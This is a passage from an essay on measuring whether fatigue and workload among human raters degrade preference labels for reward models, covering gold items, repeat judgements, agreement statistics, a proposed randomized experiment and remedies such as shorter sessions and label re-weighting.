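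Inferring a rater's state from their behaviour is harder. Long runs of the same label can come from the mix of items, and speed alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Lyu and colleagues' raters, who compared robot videos, spent less and less time on each pair as they became familiar with the task. A drop in checking may be more informative. If a rater used to open sources for half of the factual items and now opens them for a tenth, practice is a less convincing explanation, at least if the items are similar. But raters who learn that their employer counts these clicks can open a source without reading it, much as Bainbridge's operators could record a value without taking it in.

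Logs also don't record anything that happens away from the software. A rater who checks a fact on their phone will seem not to have checked it, and one who looks at the screen without paying attention will seem to be reading. Many data workers also have other jobs, so someone in the first hour of a session may be in the ninth hour of their working day. A company could ask raters at login how long they have already worked that day.

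## How to test whether workload has degraded the labels

A developer has to measure label quality separately from workload and see whether it falls when workload rises. A workload score isn't enough, because raters can stay accurate by trying harder or become less accurate by giving up. Raters often can't tell whether their own labels have suffered, either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, three of the seven people who compared stories reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed their ratings, and the other two answered "maybe".

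### Gold items

The developer hides gold items, which have known answers, among ordinary work. If raters get 85% of gold items right in their first hour and 75% in their fourth, their labels have probably become less accurate, regardless of what they report on a questionnaire.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for gold items in preference work. The answer must be certain, because a "wrong" choice means little on a pair that divides careful people evenly. The item must also look like the rest of the work. They propose using a reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about, then having experts remove the doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They suggest using a few tens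 to a hundred gold items.

An experiment with 90 raters compared gold items with a common survey check, an item that tells the reader which option to select. Raters who passed every check were more accurate on their other work than raters who failed at least one, and the gap was larger when the checks were gold items. That makes sense, because following a plain instruction only requires reading it, which an exhausted rater may still do.

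Gold items can understate the harm from workload because they need certain answers and so tend to be easy, while workload probably does most harm on harder items. Suppose half of the live items are easy and half are hard, and overload lowers accuracy from 95% to 94% on the easy items and from 75% to 60% on the hard ones. Accuracy on live work then falls from 85% to 77%, but accuracy on a set of easy gold items falls by only one point.

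Choosing gold items with a reward model adds another risk. If earlier raters favoured long answers, the reward model may be most certain about pairs where the longer answer won. A tired rater who always picks the longer answer would then pass the gold-item check.

Developers can make harder gold items by giving experts as much time as they need to label difficult outputs, or by planting an error deep in a good answer. Both methods cost more than selecting items automatically, and planted errors can look artificial.

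Gold items also become less effective with reuse. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes how, when the pool is small, workers see the same items repeatedly and flag them. It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A rater who labels 400 pairs would see 20 gold items, and one who labels 2,500 would see 50.

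Paying for good gold scores can make them less useful for studying fatigue. Suppose a company gives a bonus to anyone who gets 80% right. A rater capable of 90% can ease off until they barely pass, so a steady score near 80% may reflect the bonus rule more than the rater's condition. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, because raters adjust their effort this way, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, instead of exponentially as ordinary statistics would suggest.

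### Where gold items go in a session

A developer looking for fatigue needs gold items throughout the session. *Beyond Labels* (2026) placed them at positions 1, 2, 11, 12 and 21 to check attention at the beginning, middle and end of a short task. However, raters can easily learn fixed positions, and if the same item always comes last, the developer can't tell whether errors on it come from fatigue or from the item's difficulty. Each gold item should be equally likely to appear early or late.

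Suppose a rater judges 160 pairs in four hours, and 20 of them are gold, five in each hour. The gold pairs take up an eighth of the rater's time, but five an hour are too few to show whether that person is tiring. Even over the whole shift, a rater who gets 16 of 20 right has a measured accuracy of 80%, give or take about 18 points. But 30 such raters produce 150 gold judgements an hour, enough to reveal a large decline across the group.

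A score on gold items also means little without the details of the test. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) lists what researchers should publish about gold items, including how they chose the items, how often the items appeared, and what score led them to exclude a worker.

### Repeat items

Many comparisons have no known answer. For these, a developer can show the same pair to the same rater twice and check whether the two judgments match. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people judged how similar two AI answers were, and three of each person's 41 or 42 items were repeats. At least 12 other items separated the two showings, and the answers swapped sides the second time. Swapping also matters in preference work, because without it a rater who always picks the answer on the left would look perfectly consistent.

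Repeats can be more informative than checks by an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater as someone who judges each item carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. They point out that a careful rater may still disagree with an expert because preferences differ. To see the effect, assume that careful raters always repeat their own choice but share the expert's taste on only 75% of pairs. The rater then matches their own earlier choice with probability

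(1 + η²) / 2.

If η falls from 1 to 0.6, repeat agreement falls from 100% to 68%, while agreement with the expert falls only from 75% to 65%. Real raters are sometimes inconsistent even when careful, so the advantage of repeats over expert comparison is smaller in practice. Repeats also can't reveal a habit that a rater applies every time, such as choosing the longer answer.

The timing of repeated pairs also matters. If a pair appears in hour one and again in hour four, the test compares a fresh judgement with a tired one. Suppose accuracy is 80% early and 70% late, with independent errors. Two early judgements of the same pair match 68% of the time, an early and a late one 62%, and two late ones 58%. The clearest test therefore compares the match rate for pairs repeated within the first hour with the rate for pairs repeated within the last.

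### How noisy the baseline is

The rate at which raters repeat their own judgments is informative only when compared with the normal rate for that kind of work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

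These people had signed up for a task of about half an hour, so long shifts can't explain the result. A developer who saw 68% at the end of a ten-hour day might blame fatigue, but fresh raters could produce the same figure. If each person had a settled preference but made random errors in choosing, 68% would mean that people picked the answer they really preferred about 80% of the time.

The figure is based on 75 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 78%. The actual range is wider because only ten people supplied the comparisons. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some of the 24 mismatches may have been changes to a tie, which are less serious than reversals.

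Other tasks have very different baselines. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one expert analysing the grammar of medieval Latin documents made the same decision on recurring phrases at least 99% of the time, even weeks or months apart. Grammar has rules, and set phrases are the easiest part of it to label consistently. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled a rhetorical device in research papers, noting when it was annoying. One kept the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the other on 67. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports self-agreement of 0.73 after a week for professionals choosing between two AI answers, but the sample was only five people.

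A noisy baseline also makes a decline harder to detect. A developer needs about 360 repeated pairs in each group, with two judgements per pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat agreement from 68% to 58%.

### How agreement can mislead

Most projects already have several raters on some items, so agreement between them is the cheapest measure available. If two raters make independent errors on a two-way choice and each has accuracy a, they agree with probability

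a² + (1 − a)².

If two raters are each 80% accurate, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree 68% of the time. At 70% accuracy, they agree 58% of the time. Agreement therefore tracks accuracy well, as long as the raters' errors are independent.

An AI assistant can break that link. Suppose two rested raters both follow an assistant's suggestion on the same 60% of items and judge the rest alone, and the assistant is right 70% of the time.

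| Raters | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, working alone | 80% | 68% |
| Tired, working alone | 70% | 58% |
| Rested, both following the assistant on 60% of items | 74% | 87% |
| Tired, both following the assistant on 30% of items | 70% | 71% |

The last row is the most worrying. Tired raters seem more likely to ask a chatbot for help, and here doing so completely hides their fall in accuracy, because agreement is slightly higher than when they were rested.

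Testing the reward model on held-out labels can fail in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the test can't reveal the problem if the same strained raters produced both the test labels and the training labels. The reward model will score well by predicting the raters' shared mistakes.

Agreement is still worth recording, especially if the developer looks beyond the average. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements. If a growing share of disagreements late in a shift involve one rater choosing the longer answer, the raters may be taking a shortcut.

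### Studies that come close

None of this shows that workload caused a decline. To show that it did, researchers would have to assign workload at random, and no published experiment seems to have done so with people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also conclude that answering the question requires either direct data on raters or controlled experiments.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest design. Twenty-five people labelled dialogues for techniques of social influence, such as those someone might use to pressure a teenager. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again. The researchers also collected NASA-TLX workload scores and trained language models on the early and late labels.

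If anything, the late labels looked better. Annotators took 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6, and the experts listed an average of 3.3 consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.3. Agreement between annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. Markiewicz and colleagues think the work had trained the annotators. But everyone followed the same schedule, so practice could have hidden some fatigue, and a question-and-answer session after the first round could also have helped. The study had no gold items, and the researchers tested the models on labels that the same people had produced between the early and late ones, so a habit the annotators all shared would have counted as correct.

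Du's study randomly assigned 15 annotators to different answer formats rather than different workloads. Quality reportedly fell by 0.08 an hour with two-way choices and 0.03 an hour with sliders that let raters show hesitation. Du gives little detail about how quality was measured, so these figures are weak evidence.

In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), 22 people graded images in sessions whose median working time ranged from 32 to 125 minutes, and agreement was similar across sessions. But the sessions also differed in group size, time of day and format, and nine people attended more than one. People may also stay longer if they can still concentrate.

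Work logs can't replace an experiment either. Kaufmann and colleagues found that much of the already weak signal in their preference data's response times came from text length, so comparing slow labels with fast ones largely means comparing long texts with short ones.

### An experiment that would decide the dispute

An experiment could vary both session length and time limits. Every rater first practises until their accuracy stops improving. The researchers then randomly assign half of the raters to four-hour shifts and half to one-hour sessions with long gaps between them. Within each half, they randomly give some raters a tight time limit and others an ample one. Everyone works 16 hours in total, on pairs drawn in random order from the same pool, so item difficulty differs between groups only by chance.

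Time limits can be based on the length of each pair. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), researchers calculated reading time at 238 words a minute and made people wait that long, plus ten seconds, before they could answer. At that speed, a 300-word pair takes about 76 seconds to read, so a tight limit might be 90 seconds and an ample one four minutes.

Each four-hour shift has five gold items, all in its second half, because averaging over the whole shift would dilute a late decline. Raters on one-hour sessions see their gold items after the same total hours of work, so both groups have had equal practice. The gold items should include hard ones, and some repeat items should appear both early and late.

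The number of gold judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the answer is about 290.

Judgements from the same rater resemble each other, however, so the researchers need more of them. With 20 gold items per rater and a correlation of 0.05 within each rater, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the requirement to about 570 judgements per group, from 29 raters. A correlation of 0.2 would require about 70 raters per group. Smaller effects also require many more judgements. At a correlation of 0.05, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 2,100 gold judgements per group, from more than 100 raters.

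The same 58 raters can test both session length and time limits, because each test compares one half of them with the other. Testing whether a tight limit does more harm in the fourth hour would take about four times as many raters. At $20 an hour, wages for 58 raters come to about $19,000, plus the cost of making the gold items, so cost alone doesn't explain why the experiment is missing.

Raters should also report their workload, so that researchers can check that it differed between groups. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who compared spoken answers worked for an average of 47 minutes, and those who read the same answers as text worked for 27. The two groups rated the difficulty almost the same, at 2.50 and 2.45 out of 5. If raters found four-hour shifts no harder than one-hour sessions, steady accuracy would be weak evidence about the effects of overload.

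People who skip items or quit can distort the result. If tired raters skip the hardest pairs, their accuracy on the rest will look fine, so researchers should count skips as an outcome and include everyone they assigned in the analysis. They should also record technical problems. In one session reported in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, people skipped 402 items, but 354 of them were skipped in the first half hour, after repeated server restarts.

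Finally, the researchers train reward models on the labels from each group and test the models against expert judgements. Raters with four minutes per pair will finish fewer pairs, so the researchers should run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of labels to see whether rushed labels are worse, and once with sets of labels that cost the same in total to see whether careful labels are worth the money.

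The reward model's accuracy is not a sensitive enough measure on its own. If errors are random, a fall in label accuracy from 80% to 70% is equivalent to flipping about 17% of the labels. In Wu's experiments, flipping a similar share halved a small reward model's score gaps but had much less effect on its accuracy. The researchers should also measure the score gaps, the quality of the answers each reward model selects, and whether it favours longer answers.

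| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Heavier load lowers gold accuracy, and the reward model gets worse | Load is the limit |
| Accuracy on hard gold items is low in every group, even with ample time | Ability is the limit |
| Individual accuracy falls, but majority votes and the reward model hold up | Redundancy is enough |
| Raters disagree equally in every group, and each keeps repeating their own choices | Disagreement is information |

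If measured accuracy didn't fall, the researchers would still have to report how large a fall they could have missed. With 570 gold judgements per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points, so a measured difference of zero would rule out a ten-point fall but not a five-point one.

### What to do about a decline

A developer who suspects that labels made late in a shift are worse can check before changing anything, for about $600 at a dollar a label. They take 300 labels from the first hour of shifts and 300 from the last, mix the labeled pairs together, and have rested raters judge them without seeing the original choices. If the new choices match the early labels much more often than the late ones, the late labels probably need attention.

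The best evidence is for shorter sessions, and it comes from Ling and colleagues' study of people scoring spoken English. If raters need ten paid minutes to settle into each session, splitting a six-hour shift into three sessions adds 20 minutes, or about 6% of the shift. Many workers may welcome the change. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a survey in which workers on Prolific preferred sessions of less than an hour on average, while those on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Toloka preferred about two hours. A cap on total hours is riskier, because it cuts raters' income and may push them to another platform, where they would get just as tired.

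Rest breaks are less certain to help, since the English radiologists read mammograms for two hours without finding fewer cancers. Letting raters pause without losing a task is a small change, and it fits the evidence from crowd workers, who stayed accurate for weeks when they could stop whenever they liked.

The benefit of longer time limits is uncertain, but at $20 an hour, extending the limit from five minutes to ten raises the cost of a label from $1.67 to $3.33 if raters use all the time.

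Some of the decline may come from falling effort, which feedback can address. With "visible gold", raters see the right answer after they respond. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this on tasks such as marking objects in images. Using visible gold both at the start and at regular intervals sustained quality significantly better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses helped further. Once raters have seen the answer to a gold item, the developer can no longer use it as a hidden test, so this method needs a steady supply of new items.

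Choosing raters according to their current state is more speculative. For a master's dissertation, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a system that assigned items using each annotator's past accuracy, mood and fatigue. It reduced errors, but the annotators were simulated and programmed to become less accurate when tired. A real version would have to collect information about workers' moods, which they may not want to share.

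The developer can pay for new labels on items that have already been rated. Suppose 10,000 suspect labels are 70% accurate and rested raters are 80% accurate. At a dollar per label, replacing them all costs about $10,000 and raises accuracy to 80%. A better option is to keep each old label, add a new one, and ask a third rater only when the two disagree, which happens on 38% of items. This costs about $13,800 and raises accuracy to 86% if the errors are independent. The gain will be much smaller if the same persuasive answers mislead all the raters, and re-rating under the old time limit may reproduce the mistakes.

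Down-weighting is cheaper because it needs no new labels. When a developer combines independent votes on the same item, the best weight for a vote with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). A 70% accurate vote should therefore count about 61% as much as an 80% accurate one, and discarding it would waste information. But these weights assume random errors. If tired raters share a preference for long answers, lowering their weight reduces that bias without removing it.

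Discarding labels can remove much of the data, even when the reason seems good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeats, chance could easily produce a difference that large. Because of this difference, the researchers kept only the "much better" labels for their reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences.

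Developers can also learn the weights during training. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate an uncertainty for each prompt and scale the training penalty by it. On one test judged by a reward model, their best version won 68% of comparisons against ordinary direct preference optimisation. That version also used the strength of each preference and corrected for answer length, so the uncertainty estimates may explain only part of that result. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can reflect a difficult task, an unclear prompt or the model's own errors. To reduce the weight of overloaded raters' labels in particular, a developer still needs a record of who was overloaded, and gold items to test whether overload made their labels less reliable.
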